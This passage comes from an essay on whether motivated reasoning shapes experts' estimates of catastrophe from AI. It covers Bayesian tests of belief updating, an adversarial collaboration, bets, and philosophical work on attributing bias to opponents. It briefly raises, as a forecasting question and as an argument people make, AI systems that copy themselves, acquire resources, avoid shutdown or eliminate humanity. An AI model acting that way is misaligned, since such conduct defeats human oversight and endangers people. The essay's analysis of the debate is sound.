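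Suppose a moderate's p(doom) goes from 10% to 30%, then to 15%, 35% and 20%, as alarming and reassuring papers appear. His squared changes are 0.04, 0.0225, 0.04 and 0.0225, which add up to 0.125. His uncertainty, measured by p(1 − p), should have fallen by about that much, but it rose from 0.09 to 0.16. This suggests that he gives too much weight to whatever he read last. A single sequence doesn't prove this, because the evidence may really have been that mixed, and the sum of squared changes equals the fall in uncertainty only on average. A similar excess across hundreds of forecasters and many unrelated questions would be hard to justify.

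The opposite failure is to grow certain too smoothly. Suppose someone goes from 50% to 90% in ten steps of 4 points each. Their movement is only 0.016, while their uncertainty falls by 0.16, ten times as much. Real evidence rarely arrives so evenly, and people who read every mixed result as mild support for their own side would produce this pattern. The test would detect it in pessimists who gradually became certain, or in sceptics who steadily became less worried, if enough of them had recorded their estimates along the way.

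The test cannot detect rigidity in someone whose estimate has already stopped changing. If a pessimist stays at 95% for fifteen years, his movement and his fall in uncertainty are both zero, so he passes. He can fail only when the question is settled. If the deadline comes and humanity is fine, his estimate drops to zero, which adds 0.9025 to his movement against a fall in uncertainty of 0.0475. If he was right, the movement is tiny, and there may be no survivors to apply the test. The test therefore misses the rigidity that critics see in pessimists, and it equally misses rigidity in a moderate who has repeated 20% since 2015.

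### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for rigidity more directly, by asking people who disagreed to argue at length. In April and May 2023 they ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. They chose eleven sceptics from the tournament who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1%, nine of whom were superforecasters. The other eleven participants were concerned about AI risk, and were mostly AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

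Each person had a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks and had to summarise that person's views. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this may be humanity's most important century, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. By the end, both groups could give the other side's best arguments roughly as that side did.

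The two groups still disagreed almost as much as before. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The definition was strict, covering only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, but a large gap remained when the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity. The sceptics' median for that was 1%, and the concerned group's was 32%.

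Participants suggested about 250 questions that events might settle by 2030, and made quick forecasts on the 33 most promising. They estimated how likely each outcome was and how likely catastrophe would then be. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would shrink the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. As evidence, the concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or an AI seeking power.

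Arithmetic, rather than stubbornness, explains part of the lack of movement in these results. To go from 0.1% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence with a Bayes factor of about 250, which people seldom get from conversation. Measured in odds, the sceptics' median rose by a factor of 1.2 and the concerned group's fell by a factor of 1.33. These changes are moderate and similar in size, though only the concerned group's is noticeable in percentage points.

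The direction of the changes doesn't fit the charge of attachment to doom very well either. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates, not counting one who corrected a typing error, and four lowered them. But the highest initial estimate in the concerned group was 65%, so no pessimist of the kind critics have in mind took part.

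The participants' own explanations point to different priors. The two groups nearly agreed that AI would surpass humans at most economically useful mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% and 88%. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But the sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they did not expect AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450. The concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out when cleverer humans arrived, and expected the change in 2045. The sceptics also distrusted long chains of theoretical argument on any topic.

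None of this rules out motivated reasoning. Someone may have adopted a picture of slow change, or of human extinction like that of the mammoths, partly because he liked where it led. Rosenberg and colleagues left that possibility open, citing Kunda among others. They also found that, for both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Group loyalty could explain this, but so could trust in peers to notice important news, which Rosenberg and colleagues thought more likely. Their study could not separate the two explanations because it did not randomly assign participants' motives or peers.

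Small changes of mind are also common when scholars argue about less frightening subjects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers in other such projects whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. If disputes over ordinary theories turn out this way, the lack of a conversion in eight weeks is weak evidence of anything particular to AI.

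### Naming the evidence in advance

Pessimists and moderates would be easier to check if they said now what would change w, and by how much. These promises must obey the averaging rule. Suppose the pessimist with a w of 2% says he would raise it to 10% if no evaluator had found a dangerous ability to escape control by 2030, and he gives this a 10% chance. He must then lower w to about 1.1% if an evaluator does find one. If he refuses to lower it because he expected the finding all along, he can't honestly promise the rise either.

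This partly answers the complaint that no observation could count against pessimism. A pessimist may say that nothing he could observe before 2030 would change his view much. His critics would then at least know that his view makes no use of near-term evidence, and they could stop him from claiming the next bad test result as confirmation. Likewise, a moderate who says that good behaviour in today's models supports a benign worldview should say beforehand which behaviour would lower his w.

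A vague promise to change one's mind is easy to avoid keeping. Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that participants pictured different things when asked about an AI resisting shutdown. A worried forecaster might imagine a system that defies a powerful government, while a sceptic might imagine a harmless incident that only technically meets the definition. A similar ambiguity affected a question the panel answered in 2026, on whether the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median answer was 50%. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This did not count under the Forecasting Research Institute's rules, because the models were already out. A moderate who had promised to raise w if governments acted could reasonably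 claim that one just had, and a pessimist could reasonably disagree.

### Bets

People often challenge pessimists to bet money on their beliefs, since biased bettors tend to lose money. An ordinary bet on extinction can't work, because the pessimist would have to pay if humanity survived but couldn't collect if it died out.

The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky found a way around this in 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. This lets Yudkowsky use the money before any catastrophe. But the arrangement is also a thirteen-year loan at about 5.5% interest above inflation, so whether someone accepts those terms might depend on his need for cash rather than his fear of AI.

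A bet at larger odds would reveal more. A man who puts extinction by 2040 at 93% expects to repay such a loan only 7% of the time, so he should be willing to promise about fourteen times what he borrows, before interest. Few lenders would offer him much on those terms, because if he means what he says, he will spend the money before 2040 and may have nothing left to repay with if he is wrong. He might also refuse the loan to protect his credibility for campaigning, or because he dislikes debt. A refusal would therefore be weak evidence about his sincerity, and even weaker evidence about how he came to his w.

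Bets on test scores, revenue or accidents can be settled before any catastrophe, but like the tournament's settled questions, they may not distinguish the two worldviews, since both can predict the same near future. A bet on expert opinion might distinguish them better. The median expert on the Institute's panel now puts the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%. A pessimist who thinks that honest people will grow more alarmed as the evidence comes in should expect that figure to be much higher in 2030, while a moderate who thinks the panel has weighed the evidence well should not expect it to move in either direction. They could bet on it at almost any stakes, although a pessimist who expects the warning signs to come too late might decline this bet too.

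## What a proven bias would show, and what two opposed charges leave standing

Suppose a study eventually proved that years of public commitment had lowered a leading pessimist's w, or that shares in Anthropic had raised an employee's. This would not show that either person's belief was false, because people often believe true things for bad reasons. Many people on the other side would still treat the proof as a refutation. They would be committing the genetic fallacy, the mistake of concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from.

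The novelist and critic C. S. Lewis attacked a common form of it in the 1940s and named it "Bulverism". He imagined a boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concluded that he never had to refute anybody, because he could assume that his opponent was wrong and explain what had led him to the mistake.

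Lewis thought this got the order backwards. If a man believes he has a large balance at the bank, the only way to find out whether that is wishful thinking is to check his sums. His wishes don't matter if the sums are right, and they may help explain an error only after the check has found one.

This is good advice for much of the AI dispute. When Soares argues that humanity is too incompetent to meet several hard requirements at once, a reader can examine the requirements and the evidence of incompetence without asking what Soares wants. The advice works less well for w. A pessimist reaches his 2% by weighing hundreds of considerations, most of which he never wrote down. A reader who can't repeat the weighing has to decide how far to trust the person who did it, and motives matter to that decision.

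### When a cause is also a reason

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives an everyday example of a belief whose cause also justifies it. He might believe that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, which is usually a boy's name.

"You only think that because you work at Anthropic" could be true of someone in the same harmless way. She may be optimistic because she watched a training method succeed at work, which gives her a reason for optimism. Or she may be optimistic because she wants her shares to rise, which doesn't. Her critics usually mean that she wants her shares to rise, but the accusation is true in both cases.

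Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, considers causes of belief that are not reasons for it, as when someone says you hold a view just because you are a liberal, a Christian or an American. Such influences are so common that few beliefs would survive if every influence discredited the belief it affected. Vavova proposes the Good Independent Reason Principle: discovering such an influence should change someone's mind only as far as it gives them a good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it does not rely on the reasoning under suspicion.

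By this standard, a critic of Yudkowsky would need grounds for thinking that friends like his tend to mislead people about the future of technology. It is not enough that he might have been more hopeful with different friends. Likewise, Carlsmith should raise his risk estimate if he learns that people who join AI companies tend to become more hopeful than the evidence warrants, but he need not raise it merely because he would have thought differently if he had never joined Anthropic.

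### What it takes to dismiss an opponent

Several philosophers, including Kelly in *Bias*, have written about attributing bias to people who disagree with us. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) examines four ways to justify such attributions and thinks people can rely on them much less often than they suppose.

The crudest way to argue that someone is biased is to assume that one's own view is correct: I am right, so you are wrong, and since you know as much as I do, you must be biased. Anyone can use this argument against anyone, including people who understand the subject far better. A pessimist uses it if he assumes that w is obviously about 2% and infers that Bengio, who puts it at around 83%, must be deceiving himself.

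It is more reasonable to point to evidence so strong that nobody who has seen it could honestly disagree. Ballantyne borrows Peter van Inwagen's example of clever Flat Earth Society members who had seen photographs of the Earth from space. This argument can succeed, but few controversies have evidence like those photographs, and the one over w doesn't.

Critics in the AI dispute mostly rely on a known source of bias, such as money or fame. The philosopher David Christensen gives the model case. You are at a high-school music contest and think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, and then you find out that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without assuming that your own is right, because parents are generally poor judges of their children's playing.

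Ballantyne also asks us to suppose that Aksel's father judges these contests professionally and has trained himself not to favour his own students. You would then have much less reason to discount him, but you would learn this only by looking, and people seldom look for facts that make an opponent more credible. A critic who mentions Carlsmith's shares should therefore also mention that he published his main views before he had any, and one who mentions Yudkowsky's fame should add that he twice told his supporters he was changing course. The critic must also be free of the same influence, or the argument will discredit both sides. For example, the founders of Mechanize are poorly placed to dismiss MIRI's staff for having a financial interest in the answer, because they have one too.

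The last justification is to claim neutrality and argue that one of us is biased, it isn't me, so it must be you. The philosopher Richard Fumerton admitted to reasoning somewhat like this about his colleagues, because he thought he had more self-knowledge than many academics he knew. Most people privately think the same of themselves, so holding this belief is poor evidence that it is true.

### How far bias weakens testimony

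Suppose a critic gets past these difficulties and shows that an expert is biased. How much this should change a reader's mind depends on how often the expert would have said the same thing regardless of the evidence.

Say an expert announces that catastrophe is coming with probability 0.8 if it is, and with probability 0.2 if it is not. His announcement has a Bayes factor of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Now let m be the chance that his motive alone would produce the announcement, and suppose that otherwise he judges as before. The factor becomes

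Bayes factor = [m + (1 − m) × 0.8] / [m + (1 − m) × 0.2]

If motive alone would produce the announcement half the time, the factor is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If motive alone would always produce it, both probabilities are 1, so the factor is also 1. The last column of the table shows how likely a reader should think catastrophe is after hearing the expert, if he thought it 50% likely before.

| Motive alone produces the warning | Chance of warning if catastrophe is coming | Chance if it is not | Bayes factor | A reader's 50% becomes |
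|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 80% |
| Half the time | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Nine times in ten | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.07 | 52% |
| Always | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Proof of bias never lowers the factor below 1. It cancels some or all of what the reader learned from the expert, but it gives the reader no reason to believe the opposite. It would do so only if the expert were more likely to predict catastrophe when none was coming than when one was. That might be true of a liar who knew the truth, but not of a motivated reasoner, who believes what he says.

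In this model, a biased person's statements against their own interest keep their full weight as evidence. Suppose a company researcher has a motive to be reassuring, and half the time this motive alone makes her say that all is well. Her reassurance then favours safety by a factor of only 1.5. But she warns of catastrophe with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if it is coming and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if it is not, so her warning still favours catastrophe by a factor of 4. If Anthropic's staff do have a motive to play down the danger, Hubinger's estimate of above 10% deserves full weight as a warning, while a colleague's estimate of 1% should be discounted.

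Exposing bias on one side can still move a reader a long way, because the other side's testimony is then less opposed. Suppose a reader at 50% hears a pessimist predict catastrophe and an equally reliable moderate predict safety. Each prediction shifts the odds by a factor of 4, so the two cancel out. If he then learns that the pessimist would have predicted catastrophe half the time regardless of the evidence, the pessimist's factor drops to 1.5 and the reader's estimate falls to 27%. The fall comes entirely from the moderate's prediction, since the pessimist's bias is not itself evidence of safety. If the moderate turns out to be equally biased, the reader returns to 50%, but both predictions are weaker evidence than he first thought.

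A motive weakens a group's combined warning more when it is shared than when it acts on each member separately. If three experts each have a factor of 1.5 and their motives act independently, their combined factor is about 3.4. If one shared loyalty instead governs either all three or none of them, with equal chances, their combined warning has probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.756 if catastrophe is coming and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.504 if it is not. Their combined factor is then 1.5, the same as for one expert. A reader who discovers that MIRI's leaders or Anthropic's safety staff share such a motive should give their agreement very little weight.

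Proven bias damages published arguments much less. Soares could answer Carlsmith's questions for himself without trusting him. Proof that Carlsmith had been biased from the beginning would not make his six steps any better or worse.

Bias can still affect which arguments a writer finds and publishes. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, use "rationalization" for cases where something irrelevant, such as self-interest, makes a person favour a conclusion and then biases his search for justifications. Suppose a writer could have found ten considerations about AI, six that each multiply the odds of doom by 1.5 and four that each divide them by 1.5. Together, the ten multiply the odds by 1.5², or 2.25. If he finds and publishes only the six, a reader who thinks they are the full set will multiply the odds by 1.5⁶, or about 11, even though none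 of the six arguments is faulty. To correct this, the reader has to find the other four, which opponents may not have published.

Proof of bias therefore most weakens a person's own statement of w, the part of the case that nobody else can check. Moderates and pessimists disagree mostly about w, so the charges still matter under Lewis's rule. A reader who relies on Yudkowsky's or Bengio's overall judgement, rather than on their arguments, has good reason to care whether that judgement is biased.

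### Turning the doubt on oneself

Ballantyne compares a person who knows about bias to a pilot in a small aircraft above 10,000 feet. At that height she may develop hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the brain that impairs people's judgement while leaving them feeling sensible. A pilot who knows this should trust her fuel calculations less, even if she has rechecked them and they still look right. She needs a check that altitude doesn't affect, such as an oxygen detector.

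The physiologist J. S. Haldane and his colleagues tested this on themselves in a steel chamber. Two of them planned to spend an hour at very low pressure, but onlookers let the air back in when they saw that the two had turned blue and could hardly stand. The men's notes from that moment include the complaint that "some bastard has turned tap".

Nobody has an instrument that detects motivated reasoning. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke argued that to correct a bias, people must know that it is operating, want to correct it, have an accurate idea of its effect, and have enough control over their thinking to undo it. They were rather pessimistic about how often people, even psychologists, manage this. The usual advice is to consider the opposite, much as people did in the experiment Kunda described. But this can backfire, because someone who struggles to think of good objections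 may end up more convinced that they were right.

So a careful person has to allow for some chance that his own weighing is unsound. Let u be that chance, and let f be a fallback, the weight he would use if he ignored his own weighing altogether. His adjusted weight is

adjusted weight = (1 − u) × original weight + u × f

Ord and colleagues applied this calculation to safety reports about particle colliders. The pessimist puts a weight (1 − w) of 98% on the catastrophic worldview. If he thinks there is a 20% chance that his weighing is unsound, and his fallback is 50%, his weight becomes 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 50%, or 88%. His odds on that worldview fall from 49 to 1 to less than 8 to 1. If the risk is 95% on the catastrophic worldview and 5% on the other, his p(doom) falls from 93% to 85%. A moderate who puts 30% on the catastrophic worldview and has the same doubts raises that weight only to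 34%.

This seems to favour moderates, since equal humility moves the pessimist's estimate by 10 points and the moderate's by 4. But the pessimist can reply that the 50% fallback is itself a disputed weight. If most ways of building a superintelligence end badly, as he believes, someone who distrusts his own detailed reasoning should still expect disaster. Moderates who think of AI as an ordinary technology will want a much lower fallback. The table shows the results for three fallbacks, with the chance of unsound weighing held at 20%.

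| Original weight on the catastrophic worldview | Fallback 10% | Fallback 50% | Fallback 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 80% | 88% | 96% |
| 60% | 50% | 58% | 66% |
| 30% | 26% | 34% | 42% |

A fallback of 90% reverses the advantage. The pessimist drops by less than 2 points, while the moderate at 30% has to rise by 12. If the two share a fallback, whatever it is, doubt narrows the gap between them by a fifth, from 68 points to about 54. If each uses the fallback he finds natural, the pessimist ends at 96% and the moderate at 26%. The gap is then 70 points, slightly wider than before, even though both have allowed for doubt about their own views.

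A neutral fallback is hard to find. Someone might choose 50% because there are two worldviews, but he could just as well split the benign one into a world where alignment is easy and a world where AI progress stalls, and equal weights would then give the catastrophic worldview 33%. He could instead use other people's judgement. The mean answer of 16.2% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers implies a weight of about 12% on the catastrophic worldview, but a pessimist will say that those researchers have the same motives as any other moderate. Vavova's principle leads to the same difficulty. A person who sets aside all his reasoning about AI, because a motive may have affected any of it, has almost nothing left to base f on.

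Near-certainty is hard to keep under any of these fallbacks. Someone who puts 99.9% on the catastrophic worldview can stay above 99% only if he thinks the chance that his weighing is unsound is below 2% with a fallback of 50%, or below about 9% with a fallback of 90%. Given what Wilson and Brekke found, either would be a bold claim about one's own mind.

A person who knew the direction and strength of his bias could correct for it. If a pessimist with odds of 49 to 1 on doom suspected that he was biased towards it by a factor of 2.3, the figure Herd gives his average scientist, he would divide his odds by 2.3. He would still be a pessimist, with odds of about 21 to 1, or 96%.

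### Why each side sees the other's bias

People readily accept that bias is common, but they see much more of it in others than in themselves. The psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues called this the bias blind spot, and Ballantyne reviews their work on its causes.

One cause is that people judge themselves by looking inward and judge others by what they do. People are usually not conscious of a bias, so someone who looks inward finds none and may also remember trying hard to be fair. The Anthropic employee who could not recall ever thinking about the value of the shares was offering this sort of evidence, as is a pessimist who says he would love to be wrong. In some of the experiments, observers read or heard detailed accounts of other people's thoughts and believed the accounts, but still saw more bias in those people than in themselves.

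People also tend to assume that they see the world roughly as it is, and so conclude that something must be wrong with a well-informed person who disagrees. In a 2005 study, American and Canadian students who opposed the invasion of Iraq saw the president as more influenced by self-interest than students who supported it did. Vanity adds to the effect. In a survey of college teachers, 94% rated their own work above average.

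Suspicion of others can also be wrong. Experiments have found that people sometimes overestimate how self-serving others are. People also attribute others' behaviour to character when circumstances could explain it. A pessimist who gives the same answer on every podcast may look rigid when he has only been asked the same question, and a company researcher who is guarded about her employer's plans may have signed a confidentiality agreement.

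Kathleen Kennedy and Emily Pronin found in *When Disagreement Gets Ugly* (2008) that people saw those who disagreed with them as biased, and that this helped to explain why they chose confrontation over cooperation. When the experimenters led participants to see an adversary as biased, the participants responded more aggressively. The targets of that aggression then saw the participants as biased and responded aggressively too, in what Kennedy and Pronin called a conflict spiral.

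Accusations of bias in the AI dispute could provoke one another. A moderate who reads that his salary has corrupted his judgement will probably conclude that the pessimist who wrote it is a fanatic, and may say so. The pessimist may take that as further evidence that moderates prefer insults to arguments. The forum commenter who had studied cognitive biases saw this danger but was reluctant to keep quiet, because people who think motivated reasoning is distorting a debate also distort it if they never say so. The commenter suggested, among other things, mentioning one's own side's motives along with the other side's, which sounds less hostile if everyone accepts that nobody is exempt from motivated reasoning.

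Institutions can avoid the accusation through recusal, which Ballantyne points to. A person with an interest in a decision steps aside, so nobody has to establish whether the interest would have swayed them. An AI company could keep shareholders off the panel that judges whether a model is safe to release, as one of Carlsmith's readers in effect proposed. But people cannot recuse themselves from forming their own opinions, so recusal helps more with decisions than with w.

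### What opponents argue about

If motives were central to the dispute, we might expect the two sides to talk about them constantly, or at least to disagree about what they value. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which ran from 2018 to March 2026 and included guests from both camps. Two models independently broke each guest's case into premises, and a third reconciled their answers. Each premise was a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement.

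The models found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions on existential risk. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs. In 7,526 of them (82%), nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. The models then searched these pairs for root disagreements, which are disagreements that did not depend on another one between the same two speakers.

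| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgements | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.0% |

About two thirds of the root disagreements are about causes or forecasts. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that engineers can add safeguards as they go and well-behaved systems can stop rogue ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep modifying themselves, and thinks a failure on that scale allows no second attempt. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Yudkowsky have a more basic disagreement about whether the case for doom includes any testable claims.

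The adversarial collaboration also traced most of the disagreement to beliefs about how the world works. The podcast results have limits. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they did not check whether the models later identified the right disagreements as roots. Guests on a technology podcast may also talk more about mechanisms than they would elsewhere.

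Accusations about motives are rare in the catalogue of arguments that Koçak and colleagues compiled. Six speakers made an argument about complacency and denial, which includes the claim that researchers and institutions avoid the subject because it is unsettling. Some of the six may not have been making that claim, since the same entry also covers people who are complacent because no catastrophe has happened yet. On the other side, one speaker attributed talk of existential risk to status anxiety among prominent men in science, who are used to being the cleverest person in the room and fear losing that position to a machine. By comparison, twelve speakers argued that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity, and ten argued that no credible path to superintelligence is in sight.

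None of this clears anyone of motivated reasoning, since Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do, and a motivated reasoner would also talk about causes and forecasts. But it does show that proving a motive would settle little. If someone proved that Yampolskiy enjoys dramatic conclusions and that LeCun wants his company to prosper, nobody would know any more about whether a well-behaved AI can stop a rogue one. Koçak and colleagues worry that disagreements like this, which evidence could still narrow, may "harden into conflicts of identity and value". Kennedy and Pronin's results suggest that trading accusations can cause this.

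### Charges that fit either side

On an effective altruism forum, readers discussed why existential risk specialists give higher estimates than superforecasters. One suggested that the specialists' job security and status depend entirely on the risk being high. Another replied that AI developers gain profit and status when people think the risk is low, so the same explanation applies equally well to low estimates. It would also apply to anyone who studies nuclear war or climate change. The second reader thought motivated reasoning might well explain part of the gap, but wanted further evidence before believing it.

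Suppose a critic claims that company money biases researchers towards reassurance, so that 70% of them reassure the public when only 50% would otherwise. A researcher who reassures the public is then evidence for the claim, with a Bayes factor of 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. One who warns the public is evidence against it, with a factor of 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Now suppose the critic responds to a warning by saying that companies also profit from making their products sound powerful. His theory can now explain either statement, but it makes both equally likely, as they would be without bias. Each therefore has a factor of 1, and he learns nothing about Anthropic from hearing its researchers make either one.

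Critics treat pessimists the same way. They accuse a pessimist of protecting his reputation if he holds his estimate steady for ten years, of liking drama if he raises it, and of courting mainstream donors if he lowers it. For the charge to be evidence, a critic has to say which one of these behaviors would indicate bias before looking at what the pessimist did.

In another exchange on the same forum, a reader objected to treating AI companies like tobacco companies. Distrust of tobacco companies rests on a documented history of deception and an expert consensus that smoking is harmful, neither of which depends on guessing what their scientists want. The reader thought most people on both sides of the AI dispute were sincere. The reader argued that dismissing everyone who works on making AI more capable would mean ignoring most of the people who understand it, and compared this to deciding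 that capitalist economists are all corrupt and trusting only Marxist philosophers. A moderate who dismisses everyone with a public reputation for alarm makes a similar mistake, because he ignores many of the people who have thought longest about how AI could go wrong.
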